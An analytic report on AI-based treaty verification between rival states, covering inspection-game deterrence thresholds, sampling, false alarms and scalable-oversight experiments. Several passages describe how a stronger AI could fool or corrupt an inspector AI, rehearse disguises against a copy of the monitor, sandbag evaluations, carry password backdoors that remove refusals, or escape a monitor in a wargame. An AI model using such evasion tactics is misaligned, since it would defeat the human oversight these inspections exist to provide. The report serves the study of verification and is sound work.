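# Can a weaker AI inspect a stronger rival? Capability gaps and the limits of AI-based verification

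## What would an AI inspector do between rival states?

AI-based verification is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to check whether a state is keeping an international agreement. In the agreements considered here, rival states promise to limit how they build or use advanced AI systems, and each wants evidence that the other is complying. Some of that evidence is too large for human inspectors to read, and some is too secret for its owner to show them, so researchers have proposed giving part of the work to an inspector AI, a system that judges whether a state is complying. The inspected state, which includes the government and the firms and AI systems that work for it, also has AI, which may be more capable than the inspector AI.

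AI inspection between rival states is still a proposal. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Its aims, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, include sharing good practice in testing advanced models and opening a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents rather than anything as broad as joint governance of AI.

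### What an agreement might limit

Developers train an AI model by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, over weeks or months. Running the finished model is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, which means the chips and the processing they do.

An agreement could limit the number of arithmetic operations used in a training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses this limit as one of its worked examples because larger runs have tended to produce more capable models and inspectors can count operations. It also calls the limit a highly imperfect proxy for danger. It cites an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would have needed roughly 1,000 two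 years later, so a fixed limit would permit more capable models every year.

Another kind of rule would restrict the release of untested models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives the example of compulsory tests of how far a new model would widen access to weapons of mass destruction. If the tests showed an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce it and confirm the reduction with further tests before deploying the model on a large scale.

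States could also forbid particular uses of AI. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks contained the agreement. An inspector would therefore have no text to check compliance against. Even a written rule on military use would be hard to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. Even then, according to the paper, verification of AI-enabled weapons would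 probably be limited.

### What verification means

Scher and Thiergart define verification as processes or tools that increase one party's confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Harack and colleagues call the party that tries to show it is complying the Prover, and the party that examines the evidence the Verifier. In a mutual agreement, each state plays both roles.

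The Verifier can buy satellite images or run spies without the Prover's consent, and these will show roughly what the Prover has invested in chips and power. But they reveal little about what the chips are computing. To learn that, the Verifier needs the Prover's cooperation, such as access to sites, records or hardware, and the Prover will worry that the Verifier will also use this access to spy.

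Baker and colleagues break the task into four checks:

- that declared models and their outputs came about in the way the state claims;
- that those models, with their data and code, have the properties the agreement requires, including the reported test results;
- that the state has accounted for all the computing done at its known data centres;
- that it has no hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips, large enough for a violation.

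The last two are harder in principle, because the Verifier has to be confident that something does not exist. Baker and colleagues would combine methods for all of this. They describe six layers of evidence, from security features inside the chips to whistleblowers and interviews with staff. Several need no AI, and an inspector AI would work alongside them.

### Why a loyal AI does not solve the problem

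Even if researchers learned to build AI systems that reliably behave well, the difficulty might remain. Much safety research aims at a property called intent alignment. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an aligned AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". This definition concerns motive, not skill, so an AI that misreads an instruction or overlooks a clue can still be aligned. It also covers only the AI's relation to its principal, the person or body it works for.

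If a government wants to check on a rival, an AI aligned with that government will look for violations as well as it can. If the government also wants a secret training programme, the same AI will help to plan it and will study the rival's inspection methods for gaps. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an agreement that caps the speed at which groups of chips exchange data, which makes large training runs impractical. A state could then set its AI systems to research training methods that work within the cap. With perfect alignment on both sides, the government with the more able AI would have the advantage.

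The inspecting government needs its own AI to be aligned. Scher and Thiergart warn that a misaligned AI tasked with securing a verification regime might sabotage it. But aligning its own AI does not protect the government against its rival's AI.

One possible solution is to build AI systems that are less obedient. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on law and AI agents, discusses the "treaty-following AI" of the researchers Maas and Olasunkanmi, which would generally obey its principal but refuse any action that breaks a designated treaty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly suggests that developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model specification, the document that sets out how they intend a model to behave. If all of a state's AI systems refused to help with a violation, the state would have to carry it out without them.

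The weakness of the idea is that the inspected state trains the model and keeps it. It could train in a password that switches the refusals off, or train the finished model a little further until the refusals disappear. Scher and Thiergart note that research on preventing such tampering mostly assumes an attacker with less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, while a state might use more than the original amount if it could do so in secret. They estimate that making shared behaviour rules work would take from one year to "100?". MIRI's *Summary* of the report, a later update from their institute, states that no defence yet stops a determined attacker who holds the model's parameters. The rival would therefore face another demanding verification problem, because it would have to confirm that the treaty-following model was trained honestly and that the model in use is the same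 one.

### The jobs proposed for an inspector AI

Finding undeclared sites partly means reading more material than analysts have time for. Satellite images show new buildings and power lines, while trade data and company accounts show who is buying chips. Scher and Thiergart propose that trusted AI models classify such bulk data, though their own example is surveillance video from data centres. They also suggest that drones from several countries could follow finished chips, and the machines that print them, to their stated destinations. They prefer tracking chips to looking for buildings, because fewer than twenty factories make advanced AI chips and a modest data centre looks much like any other. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images and open sources as supplements to stronger evidence.

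To check declared records, an AI inspector could use compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, and the inspector compares verified use with the most the chips could have done. For example, a site with 10,000 chips can deliver 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the inspector confirms lawful work worth 7 million, only 200,000 remain, so a forbidden run that needs 2 million cannot have happened there that month. In practice, chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 operations may have taken 1.5 × 10^25. An honest operator would then have a large surplus to explain, and the inspector AI would have to distinguish this repetition from hidden work that a dishonest operator passes off as repetition. Methods such as re-running a sample of the declared jobs would help.

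An inspector AI could also learn what lawful work looks like from outside. Under one of Scher and Thiergart's proposals, an inspector briefly gets access to the code while the operator runs its usual approved jobs, and records the power draw and network traffic. These recordings are used to train a classifier, a model that sorts data into categories. Afterwards the inspector can leave the code alone unless the readings drift from the pattern. The temporary access is important because without it the classifier would have to judge unfamiliar software, and perhaps unfamiliar chips, run by someone who is trying to mislead it.

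An inspector testing a rival's model must know that the model is the right one and not a weaker stand-in. The two sides also want to keep secrets from each other, the developer its model's parameters and the inspector its questions. Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification* that if a state knows the questions in advance, it can prepare a model that passes while defeating the purpose of the test. The tests must also measure what they are meant to measure, and MIRI reports that in 2026 AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

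Enforcing rules about how models are used requires checking what people ask them to do. Scher and Thiergart describe an arrangement in which one country builds a classifier that the other must run on all its models' inputs and outputs. The classifier reports only "permitted" or "not permitted" to the country that built it, and a multinational committee examines the suspicious cases on computers with no outside connection. They estimate that this arrangement would add less than 10% to the cost of running the models. A blanket ban on cybersecurity questions would be easier to enforce than a ban on offensive cyber operations, because enforcing the latter requires judging the purpose of a request.

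They argue that such a classifier can miss many forbidden queries and still be useful, because a serious violation takes many queries and finding even one would have significant consequences. A classifier that recognises only one forbidden query in a hundred has a 99% chance of catching at least one in a series of 500, if its chance of catching each query is independent of the others. But a stronger AI could find a wording that the classifier always misses, and then 500 queries would be no more likely to be caught than one.

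The most ambitious proposal is an AI that studies secret material and reports only a verdict, with no sensitive detail. Scher and Thiergart call one version the "evaluations bot". Two countries would build it together and run it on each other's models inside a data centre that both trust. It could question a model, retrain it and examine its parameters, which neither government would allow a foreign official to do. Harack argues more generally for using machines in this role because human inspectors remember what they see, whereas both sides can examine a program byte by byte and confirm that it retains nothing it should not.

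That assurance is strongest for short, conventional programs. An evaluations bot would contain a trained model with billions of parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them how the model will behave. Scher and Thiergart say that a model capable enough for a given task may not be trustworthy enough to do it, and that the bot would have to resist manipulation by the model under test. It is also uncertain whether the hardware would be secure. Harack reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI developer Anthropic have already run mutually inspected code on private data from more than one organisation. But he doubts that the commercial security features now available would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

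### The case of S and W

Suppose a stronger state, S, and a weaker state, W, agree to declare every training run above a threshold. Each declaration gives the site, the amount of compute and what the finished model can do, and each state may check the other's declarations. S has the better AI, so checking is easier for S than for W. W's inspector AI has to establish that S's declarations are true and that S has declared every run above the threshold.

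S could profit from its lead in four ways.

| Route | What S does | What W mistakenly believes |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the site | Trains a model at a facility it never declared | S has no other facilities |
| Disguise the activity | Carries out a secret run at a declared site and makes it resemble lawful work | The site's records account for all its chips |
| Understate the model | Declares the run but arranges for the model to do badly in tests | The model is weaker than it is |
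| Corrupt the inspector | Misleads, tampers with or breaks into W's AI | Whatever suits S |

A stronger AI would help with each of these differently. To hide a site, S might have its AI plan how to split one large run among many small facilities. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably conceal clusters of about 5,000 of them. Disguise requires false workloads whose power use and records agree with each other. Understating a model's abilities may not take an elaborate plan, since its developers or the model itself can hold back during a test. Corrupting the inspector does the most damage, because a compromised system may keep clearing every site it inspects.

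W does not have to match S in everything, because it has the right to ask for evidence and S has to keep its story consistent across chips, buildings, electricity and people. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could also presume a violation if a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. How much these advantages help against a more capable opponent depends on two questions.

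Even if the stronger and weaker states' AI improves at the same speed, so that the capability gap between the best AI available to each stays the same, inspection could become easier or harder. The weaker state's AI would get better at reading records and the stronger state's would get better at forging them, and these effects may not cancel out. Scher and Thiergart expect AI to strengthen some verification methods, but they point out that safeguards built into chips are slow to replace. They also estimate that a leading state's most serious cyber operation might involve the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years today, and 100,000 AI systems once AI reaches the level of human experts. They think it is probably futile to design verification methods now for a world with superintelligent AI.

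The other question is whether the agreement requires parity, a gap small enough that neither side can reliably fool the other. This matters in practice because, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, the United States leads China in AI and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If every job on W's list requires parity, only states of nearly equal ability can rely on AI inspection, and an agreement could fail as soon as one pulled ahead. If only some of the jobs require it, W could build its inspections around the rest.

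## How likely must detection be to deter cheating?

The weaker state, W, can deter the stronger state, S, without catching every violation, as long as S expects to lose more by cheating than it gains. How good W's inspector AI has to be therefore depends on what S could gain and lose. Researchers have studied this trade-off since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on it. Their models are called inspection games. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines these as mathematical models of an inspector who checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation, such as a treaty, that it may have an interest in breaking. Ideally, the analysis yields an inspection scheme that leads the other party to comply.

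### The threshold

The basic idea is older than the mathematics. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, turns this into a formula. A state that complies gets 0. If it cheats, it gains G when the violation goes unnoticed and loses L when the inspector catches it. Let p be the detection probability, the chance that the inspector catches the violation at some point during the whole period in which it takes place. On average, cheating is then worth

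(1 − p) × G − p × L

and this is negative when

p > G / (G + L).

If G is 10 and L is 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 20%. W could miss nearly 80% of violations and S would still do better by complying. If G is 400 and L is still 40, the threshold is 400/440, or about 91%.

Officials have complained that such models treat every state that signs a treaty as a likely cheat. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would get by cheating.

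A government that sees AI as one more useful technology may be close to the first case. One that believes a lead in AI would settle its rivalry for good is in the second case or beyond it. As G grows, the threshold approaches 100%, and no inspector can promise that rate of detection. In principle W could threaten a larger penalty, but L would have to be 1,600 to bring the threshold in the second case down to 20%. The penalties Ikle discusses are the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political response, military measures to restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further. Most of these depend on the injured country still being able to act. If S's lead were decisive, W might be able to do very little, so L would shrink as G grew. With G at 400 and L at 4, the threshold is 99%.

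Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, reaches a similar conclusion about an agreement to declare large training runs. He argues that if a large lead brings a durable and decisive advantage, the leader has no incentive to accept monitoring. He thinks such an agreement is most plausible when neither side can be certain that a lead will last. Under those conditions, G is also modest and an imperfect inspector is good enough.

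W cannot look up S's values of G and L. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) write in *Inspection Games over Time* that analysts can often estimate such payoffs only very roughly or not at all. They also describe a dispute at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, over whether one technical standard of detection could suit states with different incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett said of the administrators who wanted a single standard, "They are looking for a technical solution of a political problem." The same objection applies to any single detection target for S and W, because the state that expects to win an AI race has more to gain by cheating than the one that expects to lose it.

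### Detection that comes too late

The formula assumes that S loses its gain when W catches it. That is reasonable if W finds a secret training run halfway through and can get it stopped. If W finds out after the model is finished, S may suffer the penalty but keep the model. Daley writes that a regime which detects a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". If S keeps the model, cheating is worth G − p × L, so p must exceed G/L to deter it. With G at 10 and L at 40, the threshold rises only from 20% to 25%. With G at 400 and L at 40, even certain detection would not deter S.

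*Timely inspection and deterrence* deals with this by setting a critical time, the longest an inspector can take to detect a violation without defeating the agreement's purpose. Avenhaus and Krieger instead let the cheater's gain grow for as long as the violation continues. In one of their examples, the inspector checks thoroughly at the end of the year and can add one surprise inspection at the end of any earlier quarter. Even if the surprise inspection never misses anything, the best random schedule leaves an expected delay of 11/6 quarters, or about five and a half months, before the inspector finds a violation. The state will comply only if the penalty is larger than what it would gain in that time. A developer can train a large model in weeks or months, so if inspections under an AI agreement were this rare, inspectors could easily find a violation only after the training had finished.

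### Keeping the inspections unpredictable

An inspector with limited resources must also decide when to inspect. Much of the later work builds on the model in Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). In this model, the inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods, and the inspected state can count the inspections as they happen.

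*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves games of this kind. In the smallest case, there are two periods and one inspection, and the state gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 from a failed one. If the state knew which period would be inspected, it would cheat in the other, so each side has to randomise. The inspector visits in the first period with probability one third, and the state cheats in that period with the same probability. The state still gains a third of a point on average, because an early inspection leaves the second period unprotected.

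Michael Maschler improved the inspector's position in 1966. He assumed that a violation is bad for the inspector even when it is caught, because the agreement has then failed. He also let the inspector commit in advance to the odds of an inspection, for example with a roulette wheel whose odds the other side can verify. Von Stengel extends this version to repeated violations. The odds stay the same as before, but the state now complies until the inspections run out and then cheats. While inspections remain, complying and cheating are equally good for the state at those odds, and the inspector could make complying strictly better by raising the odds of inspection very slightly.

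W can therefore announce how much it will inspect, but it must not let S work out which items it will choose or when it has no checks left. Avenhaus reports that regular fare dodgers in Munich often recognised ticket inspectors before the inspectors could do their job. A stronger AI might find a pattern in W's choices that W had not noticed, so W should select items using a physical source of randomness, not its analysts' judgement. W can also draw its sample from stored records after the work is done, so that S has to decide whether to cheat before anyone, including W, knows what W will examine.

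### The covert adversary

In computer security, the attacker usually has the advantage because it can try as often as it likes and needs to succeed only once. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that an agreement between states reverses this advantage. The argument supports a proposed system that would record data-centre traffic and later inspect random samples, but it also applies to other kinds of inspection.

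The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell define a covert adversary as a party that will cheat only if it expects to stay undetected. In their model, as Cankaya describes it, cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. A state that wants to keep the benefits of an agreement while secretly breaking it is a covert adversary. It has to evade detection every time, because a single successful inspection would expose it.

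The difference is large when a violation takes many steps. If S needs 1,000 separate steps and has a 99.9% chance of hiding each, it has only about a 37% chance of hiding them all. W would then have about a 63% chance of catching S, even though it misses almost every step it inspects. That is more than enough to deter cheating if the threshold is 20%, but not if it is 91%.

The reversal lasts only as long as S cares about secrecy. If S believes it can finish a decisive project before W can respond, it may accept discovery near the end, at which point it is no longer a covert adversary.

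### How a weak inspector can succeed by sampling

Now suppose S's data centres run 10 million workloads, or separate computing jobs, in the period W wants to check, and 10,000 of them belong to a forbidden project. W's inspector AI examines a random 0.1% of all the workloads. That sample contains 10,000 workloads, about ten of them illicit.

The chance of detection then depends on the recognition rate, which is the probability that the inspector recognises a violation when it examines the evidence. At a recognition rate of 5%, W's AI will recognise an average of 0.5 illicit workloads, and the chance that it recognises at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. At 50%, it will recognise an average of five, and the chance that it recognises at least one is over 99%.

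| Recognition rate | Illicit workloads recognised, on average | Detection probability | Enough for a 20% threshold? | Enough for a 91% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 18% | No | No |
| 5% | 0.5 | 39% | Yes | No |
| 25% | 2.5 | 92% | Yes | Just |
| 50% | 5 | Over 99% | Yes | Yes |

Experiments can measure how much a capability gap lowers the recognition rate. On these assumptions, though, W can make up for a low rate by inspecting more workloads. An AI that recognises 5% of violations and examines 50,000 workloads does as well as one that recognises 25% and examines 10,000. W may be able to afford this if computing time is cheap.

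Sampling works well here because the forbidden project is spread across thousands of workloads. Nuclear inspectors often have a harder task. Avenhaus and Krieger discuss stores of spent reactor fuel in which a single sealed cask contains more than enough plutonium for a bomb, so the inspector has to notice one broken seal. To have a 50% chance of finding it among 100 casks, the inspector must check 50 seals. If S could fit its project into 100 workloads instead of 10,000, W's sample would have only about a 10% chance of including one of them. Even with a recognition rate of 50%, the detection probability would be about 5%.

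The records must also be complete. Dresher warned in 1962 that a violator might tamper with the population from which the inspector draws the sample. If S leaves its forbidden workloads out of the records, no sample, however large, will contain them. W therefore needs compute accounting or some other check on completeness before it can rely on the percentages in the table.

### When one disguise always works

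Like the earlier estimate for a classifier of forbidden queries, this calculation assumes that the chances of detection are independent. S can make that assumption false by using the same disguise for every illicit workload.

An average recognition rate of 5% can describe very different situations. W's AI may have a 5% chance of recognising each illicit workload, which gives the 39% above. Or there may be many possible disguises, and W's AI recognises a tenth of them half the time and the rest never, which also averages 5%. In that case, if S picks one disguise blindly and uses it throughout, there is only a 10% chance that W's AI can recognise it at all. The detection probability is then about 10% even if W inspects all 10 million workloads, so W cannot reach even the 20% threshold by inspecting more.

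S would test its attacks before choosing one, if it could. Cankaya points out that a state can do this in secret on replicas of the verification system and use only the attacks that have proved reliable. A more capable AI would be especially useful for this, since it could try thousands of disguises against a copy of the inspector and keep the one that always passes. S may well have such a copy, because it will want to examine any software that reads its secrets. Giving S that access makes an inspector AI acceptable to it, but also lets it practise against the inspector.

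W's main remedy is variety. Cankaya cites N-Variant Systems, a software design that runs several differently built versions of a program and withholds any output until their results agree. An attacker then needs a single input that defeats every version. Inspector AIs could work similarly, with any disagreement prompting a closer look. If each of three inspectors has a 30% chance of missing a given disguise, and their blind spots are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7%. If they share the same blind spots, the chance is still 30%. Three AI models trained on much the same data by similar methods may be closer to 30%, so the 2.7% figure would need testing before anyone relied on it.

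Checking different kinds of evidence is probably safer than using different models to read the same kind. S may be able to word a request so that no language model flags it, but the wording doesn't change how many chips the job occupied or what an engineer might tell an interviewer. To avoid detection, S would have to disguise each kind of evidence and keep the disguises consistent with one another.

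Cankaya notes that if the records survive, W can re-examine them later with newer software, so a cheater has to anticipate what future inspectors will be able to see. This helps a state that is behind. If W's AI stays two years behind S's, then in two years W will have an inspector roughly as capable as the AI that designed the disguise. However, the prospect of exposure in two years may deter S from a violation that brings a small advantage, but not from one that it expects to be decisive within a year.

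### False alarms and excuses

W's AI will also raise false alarms by marking lawful activity as a violation. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, in which a test that reduces false alarms tends to increase missed violations, and vice versa. If the AI in the sampling example wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful workloads it examines, it will produce about ten false alarms in the period. If S is cheating and the recognition rate is 5%, it will produce only half a true alarm on average. About 95% of the alarms will then be false, and W will see roughly ten alarms whether S is cheating or not. At a recognition rate of 50%, a third of the alarms would be true.

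False alarms also weaken the reward for complying. In Avenhaus's model a compliant state may suffer a false accusation, which makes compliance worth less than 0. If a false alarm happens with probability a and costs the state F, the detection probability has to exceed

(G + a × F) / (G + L).

With G at 10, L at 40, F at 20 and a 50% chance of a false alarm, the threshold rises from 20% to 40%, just above the 39% that W's AI achieved. False alarms also harm the inspector, so one who trusts the other side will be tempted to stop checking, and the other side will then be tempted to cheat. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can restore compliance by always verifying and credibly announcing in advance the false alarm rate it will accept, which is another form of Maschler's commitment.

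W has to investigate alarms to tell the true ones from the false ones, and S may limit how often it can. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but every visit was also an opportunity to spy. Daley writes that neither number came from a technical calculation, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. In the sampling example, if one of eleven alarms is genuine and W cannot rank them, three visits give W a 27% chance of investigating the genuine one, and seven give it a 64% chance.

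Even a correct alarm may not prove cheating. Cankaya notes that a mismatched record does not show whether the cause was cheating, a chance hardware error or a misjudgement by the inspection software. A cheater can therefore blame a malfunction. If S can explain away half of its detected violations without penalty, a detection probability of 39% deters no better than one of just under 20%, and W falls below the lower threshold again. But if W treats every technical fault as deliberate, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of the danger of acting on ambiguous technical signs.

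Cankaya proposes that the parties test the system before relying on it, to learn which faults are common and what causes them. They should also agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive disclosures that ends with a finding of either error or malice. Cankaya leaves open what such an investigation would involve, treating it as partly a political question. S will have an incentive to keep the procedure slow and its last steps optional, and W has the most leverage over these terms before it signs.

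## How well do weaker AIs oversee stronger ones in experiments?

W's inspector AI can deter some violations with a low recognition rate, but deterring others requires a high one. Researchers can test what rate a weaker AI reaches against a stronger opponent. They have begun to do so in a field called scalable oversight, where they study whether people, or AI systems they already trust, can supervise models more capable than themselves. None of the experiments involves two states, but many have a weaker model try to catch a stronger one that is trying to deceive it.

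### Measuring the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between two AI models. The Guard, usually the less capable of the two, tries to prevent misconduct, and the Houdini tries to get away with it. Each has an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess, and the difference between the ratings predicts how often each side wins:

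Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

Here G is the Guard's rating in the game and H is the Houdini's. If the ratings are equal, the Guard wins half the time. If the Guard is 400 points behind, the power of ten is 10, so the Guard wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

| Guard's deficit in the game | Guard's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
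| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

A lead in general ability does not always bring an equal lead in a particular game. Engels and colleagues measure general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then have the models play each other and calculate two more ratings for each model in each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. A Guard that is 400 points behind in general ability wins 9% of the time only if the game favours neither side and skill in it rises point for point with general ability.

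They expect the relationship between the two kinds of rating to have three stages. Small improvements don't help a model that is too weak to play, so its skill at the game stays flat. Past some minimum, its skill rises linearly with general ability. Eventually it plays as well as the game allows, and more intelligence doesn't help. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses, for example, always draw. To test this, the researchers had models write programs for a simple counting game in which players add between one and four on each turn and the first to reach 21 wins. The results roughly followed the three stages, with some deviations among the weaker models. Such a ceiling could matter a great deal for inspection in the long run, but in their estimates for realistic games the researchers assume that neither side has reached one.

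### The four games

| Game | What the Houdini does | What the Guard does | Whose skill rose faster with general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Poses as an innocent villager while eliminating the others | Five villagers discuss who the culprit is and vote | Guard |
| Debate | Two debaters argue for opposite answers | Judges which answer is correct | Guard; the debaters' skill stayed flat |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a malicious function in a working program | Reads the program and decides whether it has been tampered with | Houdini |
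| Wargames | Plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company | Plays the company's monitor | Guard; the Houdini's skill stayed about constant |

Three of the four results favour the overseer, but two of those three are weak evidence about inspection. In Wargames, both players send lists of planned actions to a third model, which narrates what happens and decides whether the AI escaped. The narrator often reused ideas, and the same invented scientist appeared in 12% of the transcripts. The result may therefore reflect this repetition as much as the players' skill. A model that can describe an escape also may not be able to carry one out. In Debate, Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' skill to stay flat because the debaters argue against each other. On one of the four sets of questions, the judges' skill hardly changed either.

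Backdoor Code is closest to W's task because the Guard has to examine something its opponent made. The Houdini received competition-level programs and had to alter each one so that it still passed its original tests but gave a wrong answer for one chosen input. The researchers removed all comments from the code and took a majority vote of five judgements by the Guard. Even the strongest Houdinis did not clearly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards, so the game gives the Guard an initial advantage. But as general ability rose, the Houdinis improved faster than the Guards.

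This improvement came from more capable models more often producing a backdoor that worked. Once a backdoor worked, a stronger model's version was no more likely to get past the Guard than a weaker model's. If this held for treaty violations, a more capable S would successfully carry out more of them, but W's inspector would recognise about the same share. That would be good for W, but the test was mild. The backdoors had to pass only automatic tests and were often obvious to humans, whereas real attacks may be spread across many files. As described, the scoring also has no penalty for flagging clean programs, so a Guard that flagged everything would score well. Such an inspector would raise too many false alarms for W to use.

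Engels and colleagues conclude that people designing oversight should look for games in which the Guard starts with an advantage and gains more from general intelligence than its opponent does. W has some choice of game when it negotiates what it will inspect.

### Overseeing in steps

Overseeing a much stronger model might be easier in stages. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks one that is slightly stronger. If the stronger model passes, it is trusted to check the next, and so on up to the most capable. Each step is easier because the gap is smaller, but every step has to succeed, so more steps mean more chances of failure.

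Whether adding intermediate steps helps depends on the game. Suppose skill rises point for point with general ability, the Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally able Houdini, and the final target is 800 points more able than the first Guard. If the first Guard oversees the target directly, it is 400 points behind in the game and wins 9% of the time. With two equal steps, each game is even and the chance of winning both is 25%. Four steps raise the chance of winning every game to 33%. Without the initial advantage, extra steps lower the chance of success. Across a gap of 400 points, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps about 6%.

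Engels and colleagues applied this calculation to their four games, choosing the best number of steps for each. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimate that oversight succeeds 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. The rates fall further as the gap widens.

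All four numbers are projections, made by extending the fitted lines beyond the data. The fourteen models in the study had Chatbot Arena ratings between 1103 and 1377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. A gap of 400 points is therefore a severe case for W, wider than the gap between a small open model and one of the leading models of early 2025.

W could use nested oversight on its own models, with each generation checking the next, but only up to its best model. Going further would require trustworthy models that are stronger than W's best and work for W, and only S has models that strong. W's best model would therefore have to oversee S's model directly, in a single step. Since the estimates already use the best number of steps, W's chances in one step can be no higher than these figures and may be lower.

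Even so, a low recognition rate per check can be enough when W checks many things, as long as no single disguise always works. In the earlier sampling example, a 10% recognition rate would give W a detection probability of about 63%, which meets the 20% threshold but not the 91% one.

### Weaker judges and stronger debaters

Debate is the method researchers have studied most. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. There is a mathematical theory of when this should work, but experiments have had mixed results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues found smaller and less reliable benefits when the judge could see everything.

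*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. In the experiments, one copy of the stronger model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and another copy agrees or disagrees with it. The weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. The paper compares this with consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the proposer. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by always giving the same verdict.

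| Stronger model | Weaker judge | Problems solved alone (stronger / weaker) | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
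| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The two pairs with the widest capability gaps both benefited from debate, so a much weaker judge could still be useful. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. Both conditions failed in the two pairs that showed no benefit. Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the rate at which judges approved wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. For an inspector, that would mean clearing fewer violations. But five pairs are a small sample, and a computer can check the answers to both kinds of problem, whereas it can rarely check a state's account of what its data centres are for.

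*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements over three turns each, and the judges were either people without expertise or other AI models. About half the people began with a mistaken view of the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Hearing from a single consultant brought no improvement.

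The AI judges did not benefit consistently. When the researchers gave them no prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing, because two stronger models persuaded it to abandon correct answers. W would be in a similar position if it let its inspector AI listen to explanations the inspector could not check.

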